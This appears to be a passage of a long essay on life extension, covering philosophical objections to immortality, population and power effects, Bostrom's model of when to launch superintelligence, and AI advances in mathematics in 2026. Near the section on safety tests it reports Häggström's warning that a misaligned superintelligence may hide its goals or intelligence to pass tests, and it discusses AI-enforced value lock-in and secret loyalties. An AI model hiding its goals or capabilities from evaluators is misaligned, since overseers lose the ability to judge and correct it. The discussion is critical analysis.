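Gradual change helps here too, though less completely. Suppose a person replaces a tenth of their concerns every decade. About 59% of the original concerns remain after 50 years, 4% after 300 and almost none after 1,000. Yet at every age they share nine-tenths of their concerns with the person they will be ten years later, which is a good reason to want those ten years. Unlike copying, gradual change also leaves a single continuous life.

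Williams is right that a 30-year-old has little reason, given their present aims, to care about their life at age 1,000. But few 20-year-olds want to reach 80 for the sake of what they will care about then, and people who do reach 80 don't usually regret it.

Mitchell-Yellin argues that if Elina has lost all her categorical desires, then by Williams's own test she is no longer Elina, so she can't be the one who is bored. If she still has them but they no longer move her, something other than desire must explain what it is to care. Mitchell-Yellin suggests that values explain it. To value something is to think it good, respond to it emotionally, and see reasons to protect or promote it. On this view, the main threat to a very long life is that the things a person values will disappear from the world. For example, a singer might still love opera after 300 years but find that nobody performs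 it.

If only one person had the elixir, they would lose everyone they knew. With everyone taking it, people could keep their friends for centuries but might still lose familiar languages, landscapes and ways of life.

### Does value depend on scarce time?

Scheffler's argument in "Fear, Death, and Confidence," part of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), doesn't depend on boredom. He holds that people can reasonably fear death and yet need it to stay confident that what they do has value. Human beings formed their values in lives that end, where time spent on one thing can't be spent on another. He doubts that creatures with unlimited time would be guided by ideas of value at all.

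Oskam and Buben (2026) discuss three objections to immortality in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*. The first is that a life needs stages, such as youth and middle age, which take their meaning from their place between birth and death. The second is that ideas such as danger, loss and safety depend on the possibility of dying. The third is that limited time forces people to decide what is worth doing.

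Scheffler's point about danger depends heavily on an assumption he makes in a footnote, that an immortal is never at risk of death. People who had merely stopped ageing could still die, and danger would matter more to them than it does to people now. Suppose a motorcycle trip carries a one in 10,000 chance of death. On average, that risk shortens life by about two days for someone with 60 years left and by 52 days for someone with 1,430 years left.

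His point about time is stronger. Under Gompertz's law, as fitted to American men, a 70-year-old man who puts off a project for ten years has about a 30% chance of dying before he starts it. At a constant death rate of 0.07% a year, the chance is 0.7% at any age, so death would hardly ever be a reason to hurry.

How much the lack of a fixed end matters depends on how much of people's sense of urgency comes from death. Oskam and Buben argue that life has many deadlines other than death. Nobody can do everything at once, a person can lose someone's affection for good, and no one can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once the contests have stopped. Scheffler accepts that immortality would leave some scarcity of time, but thinks the scarcity that death imposes is the most important kind. Young adults are a partial test. They are very unlikely to die in any given year, yet they take choosing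 a career or a partner seriously. But they also know that old age is coming, so the test doesn't settle the question.

The loss of life stages looks less serious. Oskam and Buben draw on Henri Bergson, a French philosopher who held that people experience time as a continuous flow and divide it into moments only when they reflect on it. A child becomes an adult gradually, and what people expect of each age varies between cultures and centuries. Nobody experiences their own life as a completed series of stages, because nobody can look back on it after death. Oskam and Buben prefer the philosopher Chappell's image of life as an indefinitely long rope, in which each strand is a project and new strands begin as old ones end. People who didn't age would still grow up, and could then start one career or family after another.

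Oskam and Buben also notice that Scheffler's argument concerns people's *awareness* that they will die. If awareness matters, indestructible people who wrongly believed they could die might keep their values. In that case, death itself is not what gives life value. People with indefinite lifespans could still die, so they would not need the false belief.

### The full cup

Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living much longer makes a person no better off. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which is about people getting the same share of life as others. If most people lived to 500, a fair share would presumably rise to 500, but on the full cup view about 70 years would still be enough.

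Williams quoted Aristotle's remark that a good thing is no better for being eternal, just as something that stays white for a long time is no whiter than something that stays white for a day. A longer life does not make any single day better, but it can provide more good days, which is what people who want longer lives usually want.

Bostrom objects that the full cup view confuses age with the troubles that now come with it, including illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of independence. Extra years with those troubles may understandably have limited appeal. But if people of 90 had healthy young bodies, and friends and family who could also expect to live long, it is hard to see why their 71st year should have been worth so much less than their 69th.

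He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or more, which measured how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. If life after 70 added nothing, they would have lost nothing by giving up time, and they should have traded a lot of it for even a small improvement in health.

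The people who would make decisions for the patients underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

This is good evidence that many people over 80 value their lives, but it covers only a single year, so it is weak evidence about whether people would value living for centuries. The patients who survived to the second interview may also have been healthier than those who died. The result only partly fits Bostrom's explanation, since these patients had many of the ills of age and still valued their time. Perhaps younger people imagine old age as worse than it is, which would also help explain why a full cup at 70 sounds plausible.

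A more moderate view is that each extra year adds value, but less than the year before. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He uses a curve from health economics in which value is proportional to length raised to the power of 0.74. By that measure, 1,400 years would be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, although they are 35 times as long.

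### A life that one can leave

According to IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, people in this debate often misunderstand one another because they mean different things by an immortal life. One of the most important differences is whether a person can choose to end it. Elina could end hers by refusing a dose. Her story may show that she lived too long, but it hardly shows that she was wrong to take the elixir at 42.

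If people can choose to die, Williams's argument becomes a prediction that everyone would eventually want to. Even if he is right, that is no reason to refuse treatment for ageing, because a person could have the good centuries without enduring endless bad ones. Gorman's warning about betting on one's own psychology also loses most of its force, since a losing bet is much less frightening when one can end it. The worry about regret weakens for the same reason. Oskam and Buben note that a true immortal could never escape an unbearable life by dying, but this doesn't apply to someone who can die.

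The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having to choose every week between living another week and dying painlessly within minutes. Nagel would choose the extra week. Fischer writes in The Philosophers' Magazine that he would too, every time, and that this is equivalent to choosing to live for ever. The choices aren't quite equivalent, because someone who chooses weekly can later change their mind. A person could sensibly take the extra week every time it was offered and still turn down an eternity they couldn't escape.

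Being able to end one's life is a weaker answer to Scheffler, because the option of dying later doesn't make time scarce now, and people who set a date for their own death could always move it. It doesn't answer the full cup view either, because extra years could be worth little even if living them is optional. But that view gives people only less reason to want a longer life, not a reason to avoid one.

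The freedom to end one's life would also bring dangers. Fear of death might keep some people alive long after their lives had stopped being good, while others might end their lives in a despair that would have passed. If 0.1% of people did so each year, the average remaining life would fall by more than half, as it would with an equal risk of catastrophe. Since each of them would lose centuries, there would be a strong case for long waiting periods and for treating depression first.

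People who lived as emulations might not have this freedom. Whoever owned the computer could keep a person running against their will, or restore them from a backup after they had chosen to stop. Williams's argument would then regain much of its force, because someone who became as bored as Elina could not end their life as she did, by refusing another dose.

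## What would people who do not age do to population, power and change?

Even if a very long life is good for the individual, a society of long-lived people might become overcrowded, resistant to change or unable to remove its rulers. Overpopulation is the oldest of these worries and the easiest to check.

### Would the world fill up?

Suppose nobody ever dies and a founding generation of *N* people, half of them women, has 1.5 children per woman. If later generations follow the same pattern, the next has 0.75*N* people, the one after it 0.75² × *N*, and so on. The total population is *N* × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …), which approaches but never exceeds *N*/(1 − 0.75), or 4*N*. With two children per woman, every generation adds another *N* people, so the population grows steadily. With more than two, each generation is larger than the last and growth is exponential.

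| Children per woman | Total after 10 generations | Total after 20 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.5*N* | 2.5*N* | 2.5*N* |
| 1.5 | 3.8*N* | 4.0*N* | 4*N* |
| 1.8 | 6.5*N* | 8.8*N* | 10*N* |
| 2 | 10*N* | 20*N* | None |
| 2.5 | 33*N* | 343*N* | None |

Many countries already have well below two children per woman. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* lists 1.16 in China, 1.64 in Brazil and 1.98 in Bangladesh. About half of the world's eight billion people are under 31. If that half and its descendants had 1.5 children per woman and nobody died, their number would approach 16 billion, and the world total, including the older half, would approach 20 billion.

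Accidents would eventually stop even the steady growth. If women had just enough children to replace themselves and 0.07% of people died each year, the population would level off at about 48*N* after thousands of years.

These limits depend on how many children a woman has over her lifetime, and women who did not age might never reach menopause. If they had 1.5 children per century rather than per lifetime, the population would double roughly every 120 years. Even if the average is low, a minority might have large families. Suppose 1% of the founders, and all their descendants, have three children per woman. After 20 generations, or about 600 years, that group would number 66*N*, while everyone else would have levelled off near 4*N*. The group would stop growing exponentially only if more than a third of its children in each generation chose to have smaller families like the majority's.

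The most detailed projection covers Sweden. *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2010) starts with the country's 9.1 million people in 2005, keeps fertility at that year's level and assumes that death rates stop rising at age 60. After 100 years the population is 11.0 million, an increase of about 22%. *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, an essay by More that argues for life extension, gives the figures for the study's other scenarios. The population falls by a third without treatment and by 28% if a tenth of Swedes take it. It rises by 47% if treatment starts at 40 and returns people to the death rate of a ten-year-old.

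The 22% scenario is milder than it sounds, because it gives men a median lifespan of 134 years and women 180, which implies that people over 60 still die at roughly ten times Bostrom's rate of 0.07% a year. The study was also supported by the Methuselah Foundation and the SENS Foundation, which promote anti-ageing research. But fertility has since fallen, which slows population growth. Statistics Sweden's *The future population of Sweden 2025-2070* (2025) reports that Swedish fertility reached its lowest recorded level in 2024.

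Nobody has made a similar projection for the whole world. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the two demographers say they chose Sweden for its unusually good records, and that a world forecast would depend on assumptions about future fertility. In countries where women still have four or five children, an end to ageing would add to already fast population growth.

### Old ideas and young minds

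The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins only when its opponents die and a generation that grew up with it takes over. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea on American medical research. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They compared the 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

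After a death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than the comparison predicted, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the field's main questions but used newer ideas and mostly did not build on the star's work. The number of outsiders' papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of rarely cited ones did not rise.

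Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to compete with a famous scientist, rather than because old scientists become rigid. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was larger for the most eminent ones. Few of the stars were in a position to shut newcomers out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the government panels that award grants and only three had edited journals. A treatment that kept brains young might reduce rigidity, but it would not make a star less famous, so an ageless star could discourage newcomers for centuries.

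That would change the direction of science more than its quantity. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers published no more in total than before, because they gave up work in other fields to enter the new one. Medicine also lost 452 very productive people to the deaths. The study can't show what would happen if no leader in any field ever left, because outsiders always had other fields to go to, some of which had recently lost their own stars.

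Public opinion can change faster than generations replace one another. In Gallup's polls, American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. Unless older people had changed their minds, support would have reached only about 60%, even if everyone who came of age in between had supported it. But this case may be unusual. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared the same Americans' answers over several years and found in 2020 that, on most questions, adults rarely change their views for good. A society without deaths would probably still change, but more slowly on questions where people form their opinions early and keep them.

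### Rulers who do not die

On 3 September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing long life as they walked to a military parade in Beijing, according to Reuters' *Hot Mic Picks Up Putin, Xi Discussing Organ Transplants, Immortality* (2025). Putin said through an interpreter that people could keep replacing their organs and perhaps even become immortal, and Xi replied that there was a chance of living to 150 this century, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and Immortality* (2026). Both men were 72, and Putin had been in power since 2000.

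Transplants are unlikely to make people immortal, because ageing affects the whole body (Semafor, *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment*, 2025). But the exchange shows that Putin and Xi, two of the world's most powerful men, have thought about immortality. Putin later said that longer lives would have "social, political, and economic consequences" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Stopping the clock*, 2025).

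An end to ageing would prolong a dictator's rule most if he were already secure. Suppose a man takes power at 50 and would die at 80 if he aged normally. If he has a 5% chance each year of losing power in a coup or revolt, he will rule for about 16 years on average, or about 20 if he does not age. If the yearly chance is 1%, ending ageing raises his average rule from 26 years to more than 90. Ageless rulers are therefore most dangerous where nobody can remove them, and armies of obedient machines would make more rulers impossible to remove.

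A dictator's death rarely ends the regime. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. But a new leader of the same regime can govern very differently. The Chinese Communist Party kept power when Mao Zedong died in 1976, yet within three years it began to open the economy, which Mao might never have allowed if he had lived on without aging.

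Wealth could also become more concentrated if its owners did not age. A fortune that grows 1% a year faster than the economy, because its owner reinvests nearly everything, would make up a share of the economy 20 times larger after 300 years. If the owners died every 30 years and each heir paid a 40% inheritance tax, the share would instead shrink to about an eighth of its original size. Oxford's older colleges, which have no natural lifespan, have held land since the Middle Ages without coming to own most of England, largely because they spend most of what they earn. Individuals could do the same, but a few determined savers would be enough to concentrate wealth.

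### Lock-in without long-lived rulers

A regime could lock in its values even if people still aged. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could preserve a set of values far longer than any person could. The regime's founders would first build AI systems that understood their values in detail, including how to apply them to cases nobody had foreseen. They would store exact copies in many places, and computers would regularly compare the copies and repair any errors. To settle disputes about what the values required, the regime could start up an original copy and ask it. This would keep the meaning of the rules from drifting the way a constitution's does when each generation of judges reinterprets it. Machines would also do the policing and fighting.

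Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such a regime could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if no rival was strong enough to overthrow it. This would require AI that stays aligned with its makers, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and one power that dominates all the others. AI could then keep enforcing a dictator's values after he died at 80. An ageless dictator would preserve them less reliably, because he could change his mind or die in an accident.

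A cure for ageing therefore adds most to the danger before such AI exists, or if it never does. Once it exists, the loyalties of AI systems matter more than the ruler's age. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, proposes audits that look for AI systems with a secret loyalty to one person or group, but notes that there has been little experimental work on the threat.

### Who gets the treatment first

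More expects the first treatments that lengthen the maximum lifespan to be expensive and to reach rich countries first. Access to medicine is already very unequal. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* gives men a life expectancy of 65.6 years in Azerbaijan and 82.7 in Hong Kong, a gap of 17 years. The gap between two countries could exceed a thousand years if only one of them could stop ageing.

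Drugs against HIV are a useful precedent because people must take them for life. In 2000 a year's supply cost more than $10,000, and very few Africans could get it. Competition from generic manufacturers, along with large amounts of foreign aid, cut the price to under $100. By the end of 2024 about 77% of people with HIV worldwide were receiving treatment, according to the UN agency UNAIDS, but millions had died waiting for it. Insulin has spread less well, and many people in poor countries who need it still can't get it more than a century after its discovery.

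Medical advances often spread, but slowly, and only when someone pays. A pill against ageing would probably become cheap once its patents expired, while a treatment that required surgeons or cells grown for each patient might stay expensive for much longer, unless machines could do the work. Governments would have a financial reason to help. More cites an estimate that slowing ageing enough to add 2.2 years of mostly healthy life would be worth $7.1 trillion to the United States over 50 years. The state would save money only if it also raised the pension age, because no pension fund could support a thousand years of retirement after 45 years of work.

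Withholding the treatment until everyone can have it, as some people propose, would make lifespans more equal but wouldn't lengthen any poor person's life. Early buyers might also pay for the research that later makes the treatment cheap. The stronger objection to unequal access is that people who stopped ageing 30 years before everyone else could use that time to acquire land, companies and political offices that they would then never have to give up.

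### Term limits, taxes and a longer view

Term limits would deal directly with people who stay in office too long, and they would matter more in an ageless society. The nine judges of the United States Supreme Court, for example, serve for life, and at a death rate of 0.07% a year, one of them would die only about once every 160 years. Term limits have worked in many democracies, where the person leaving office can't easily change the rules, but they have failed where rulers have that power. China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018, and in 2020 Russia changed its constitution so that Putin could stay in office until 2036. The limits would therefore need to be in place before ageless rulers take office.

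A wealth tax could replace the inheritance taxes that ageless people would never pay. A tax of 1% a year would stop the fortune in the earlier example from outgrowing the economy. Switzerland has taxed wealth for over a century, so such taxes can work. But the number of OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) with a wealth tax fell from 12 in 1990 to four in 2017. Governments found that the taxes raised little money and that rich people moved their assets elsewhere.

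Supporters of life extension often add that people who expected to see the far future would take more care of it. A little evidence supports this. In experiments published in 2011 by the psychologist Hal Hershfield and his colleagues, people who saw a digitally aged image of themselves chose to put more money into retirement savings than people who saw their present face. But those were small hypothetical choices about the next few decades, and many people neglect their health and savings even on that timescale. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year would pay only about 38 cents today to avoid losing $1 million in 500 years. Ageless people might learn to be more patient, but there is no evidence from lives that long.

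## Should superintelligence be hurried to save people now alive?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could end ageing, tens of millions of people would lose the chance of a very long life with each year of delay. But a superintelligence that nobody could control might kill everyone, and researchers need time to reduce that risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper behind the 1,400-year estimate, Bostrom calculates how to balance the two dangers. He is answering people who want to stop AI development, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. Bostrom points out that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation.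 He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some critics make, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

The paper takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, in this case those now alive. Future generations are left out, and this assumption affects the result more than any other.

### Launching now or never

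In the simplest version, the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400 years if all goes well and none if it kills everyone. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

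In general, launching raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If years after the launch are twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

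The limit stays high even if a cure for ageing is unlikely. Suppose an aligned superintelligence had only a 10% chance of finding one, and otherwise left lifespans as they are. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would still be 77%.

Launching can give a higher average even when it would probably kill everyone. With a 96% chance that everyone dies at once, it still gives an average of 56 years, compared with 40 without launching.

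A reader made a related objection when Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong. Under one of its footnotes, the risk can also mean the share of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, would then be as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. The reader argued that the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to continue the human race.

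Bostrom replied that he didn't mean to call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure marks only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and it doesn't account for how the gains and losses are shared. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. His first point is fair, though it means nobody should quote the figure as advice. The second is less convincing, because people who launch a machine they expect to kill everyone are doing more than letting technology advance.

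### How long to wait

A better question is when to launch, because safety research could lower the risk in the meantime. Suppose the risk is *p* and falls by a fraction *r* of itself each year. A year's wait then adds about *r* × *p* to the chance of success, which was 1 − *p*. It also costs the lives of the people who die during the year. Waiting therefore pays as long as

*r* × *p*/(1 − *p*) > *m*₀

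For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. At first, waiting improves the chance of success by 10% a year in relative terms (10% × 50%/50%), far more than the 2.5% of people who die each year. When the risk reaches 20%, after ln(50/20)/0.1, or about nine years, the improvement is also 2.5% (10% × 20%/80%), and it is time to launch.

Bostrom gets 9.4 years for this case. His figure is slightly higher because he also counts the ordinary years that people live while they wait, which lowers the stopping point to a risk of about 19%. His results for other cases include these:

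| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if the risk falls very quickly and hardly worthwhile if it falls very slowly. The best time to launch can also come while the risk is still high. If a 50% risk falls by only 5% a year, for example, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%.

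The assumed death rate of 2.5% is much too high for the near future. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the real number is 62 million, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a rate of 0.8%, his formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The true wait would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, because today's population will die faster as it gets older.

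The best date also depends on a person's age. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at a continuous 10% a year, Gompertz's law, fitted to American men, implies that a man of 80 would do best to launch after about two and a half years, when the risk is 39%. A man of 40 would do best to wait about 19 years, until the risk is 7%. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to hurry, and adds that giving extra weight to the worst off is also a reason to launch sooner. The "full cup" view would favor a longer wait, because on that view old people have little to gain and young people have much to lose.

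### Impatience and better lives

Many people care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as this one. At that rate, the 1,400 years of life with superintelligence are worth only about 33, while the 40 years without it are worth about 18. Life with superintelligence is then worth less than twice as much as life without it, so people should accept much less risk to get it.

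He then assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, and finally that each extra year is worth less than the one before. The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The waits are Bostrom's figures for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. The limits below the first row follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best wait |
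|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Later life also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 61% | 8.4 years |

The best length of delay changes much less than the limit on lifespan does. People who wait for safety research still expect to get most of the benefit, so its exact size matters less than their chance of living to see it.

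### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that humanity should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it into full use. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems that may differ from it in important ways. Afterwards they can test AGI itself and use it in their research, so he expects rapid progress at first and then diminishing returns.

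In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three to four months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. A starting risk of 50% would drop to 35% after the first phase and to 26% after 1.3 years. Five more years would lower it only to 20%, so he finds it best to launch after 1.3 years.

If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, Bostrom finds it better to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. AGI would then launch at a risk of 26%, whereas waiting the full five years before the pause would reduce the risk to 20%. Waiting therefore raises the chance of success from 74% to 80%, a relative improvement of about 8%. At Bostrom's death rate, 12% of people would die during the extra five years, which makes hurrying look better. But at the real rate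 about 4% would die, so people who don't discount the future would do better to wait.

Bostrom chose these rates of progress as illustrations, and nobody has measured them. His advice also depends on someone being able to pause development. He thinks a pause would do the least harm if the leading developer gave up some of its lead, but he puts current leads at a few months, less than the 1.3 years his scenario calls for. Government bans could last longer, but he worries that they might drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. In a close race, developers could easily follow his advice to move quickly and then be unable to pause.

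With safety tests, developers would decide when to deploy an AGI based on the results instead of setting a fixed date. Bostrom imagines a new AGI whose risk could be 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and nobody knows which. Researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. If AGI existed today, the best policy would lead to an average wait of 1.4 years for a system that started at 1% and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%.

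This assumes that a dangerous machine can't cheat on safety tests. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superintelligence may well hide its goals or its intelligence, and that today's systems already show the beginnings of the self-awareness this requires. If so, passing a series of tests would be weak evidence of safety.

Better medicine would weaken the case for haste. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, with no help from AGI, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. About as many people would die in those 50 years as now die in ten. One reader on LessWrong complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The possibility deserves more weight, since narrow AI tools might help treat ageing without anyone launching a superintelligence.

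### Counting people not yet born

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. Delay is an enormous loss on this view too, because every year stars burn energy that could have supported future people. But that loss is a tiny fraction of what extinction would destroy. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's figures lead to a similar answer, since the reachable universe would take about 55 million years to shrink by 1%.

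The number of people at stake is very large. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* cites Bostrom's 2014 estimates of at least 10³⁵ future human lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital people count.

Even on this view, humanity shouldn't wait forever, because something else might destroy it first. The rule for when to launch stays the same, but the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replaces the death rate. Suppose that chance is 0.1%. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year, the best wait would be about 39 years, until the risk was 1%. With a starting risk of 10%, the median estimate in the latest survey of AI researchers, the best wait would be 23 years. Under Bostrom's person-affecting model, it would be best to launch at once.

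A superintelligence that protected humanity from other dangers could therefore be worth some risk even to people who care about the distant future. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. He found that selfish people should accept a higher risk.

The economist Charles Jones weighed the risk of extinction against greater wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year that people use it. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should use it for 40 years. They would be about 55 times richer if they survived, but would have a one in three chance of dying out. If the benefits of income level off faster, they should stop after four or five years, at a total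 risk of about 4%.

Jones found that people should accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money, but an extra year of healthy life is worth as much as ever. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on longer lives than on greater wealth.

### Preferences and consent

Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of what people want. He suspects that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also cares about future generations, and the calculation gives that concern no weight.

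Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those now alive. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. The wish for humanity to continue has no similar opposing wish, because hardly anyone wants humanity to end.

The strength of that wish is less clear. In 2019 Stefan Schubert and two colleagues asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80% to everyone was a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to 80%. When the researchers asked people to assume that survivors would have a very long and good future, more than three-quarters thought so. Many people seem to care about humanity's future once they think about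 it, but they don't readily think about it unprompted.

On LessWrong, Bostrom said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", which gives some weight to each of several ethical theories, and he thinks it useful to work out what each implies. Häggström had expected a defence of this kind and doesn't accept it. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, when policymakers may act on it before the other half appears. Häggström has been consistent, since in 2016 he also warned politicians against taking Bostrom's calculations about vast future populations literally.

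Even a modest concern for future people lengthens the wait. The LessWrong reader who objected to the 97% figure also reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%, and people now alive could still expect about 1,000 more years of life on average.

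Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but a few companies could launch superintelligence on behalf of eight billion people. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring it from a solid majority of the world's population.

When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He also expects the real decision to come from a far from ideal process. His answer justifies the analysis but doesn't entitle anyone to act on it. A vote might well favour waiting even if everyone thought only of their own lifespan, because the half of humanity that is under 31 can wait much longer than the average person in Bostrom's model.

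## In what ways could humans lose their central place?

People who survive the arrival of superintelligence might spend their extra centuries in a world that other minds run. Humans could lose their central place in four ways: they could stop being the most capable thinkers, their work could become unnecessary to the economy, they could lose power over the future, or their interests could stop counting the most.

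Any one of these can happen without the others. A king can rule ministers who are much cleverer than he is, so machines might outthink people and still take orders. Humans could also lose their wages to machines no cleverer than themselves, as they do to Hanson's ems. People can do work that others depend on and still have almost no power, as enslaved people did on American plantations. People might decide that some machines have richer feelings than humans and put those machines' interests first, even while humans still held every office. Conversely, Tegmark's benevolent dictator looks after human interests in a world where humans decide very little.

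The fourth sense is a moral question, but the other three are largely factual, and a good deal of evidence about the first appeared in 2026.

### Ability: the mathematics of 2026

Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting, warned in 2026 that humans would soon no longer be the most capable or intelligent actors. One reader asked, "capable of what?" The clearest answer is mathematics, because a computer can check whether a proof is right or wrong.

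In 2000 the French mathematician Alain Connes called the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a $1 million reward each, "totally inaccessible to computers". In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of them, on the motion of fluids, in 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 350 further results. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that some of those papers later needed correction or withdrawal.

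The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Posed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, it concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. The hypothesis states where a certain function equals zero, and its truth tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from the value given by a smooth formula.

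Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admitted in a footnote that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints.

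The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. That is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to check that it is the right statement. Two independent groups of specialists confirmed the result the next day.

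Few people had expected it so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof. Understanding AI reports that a panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

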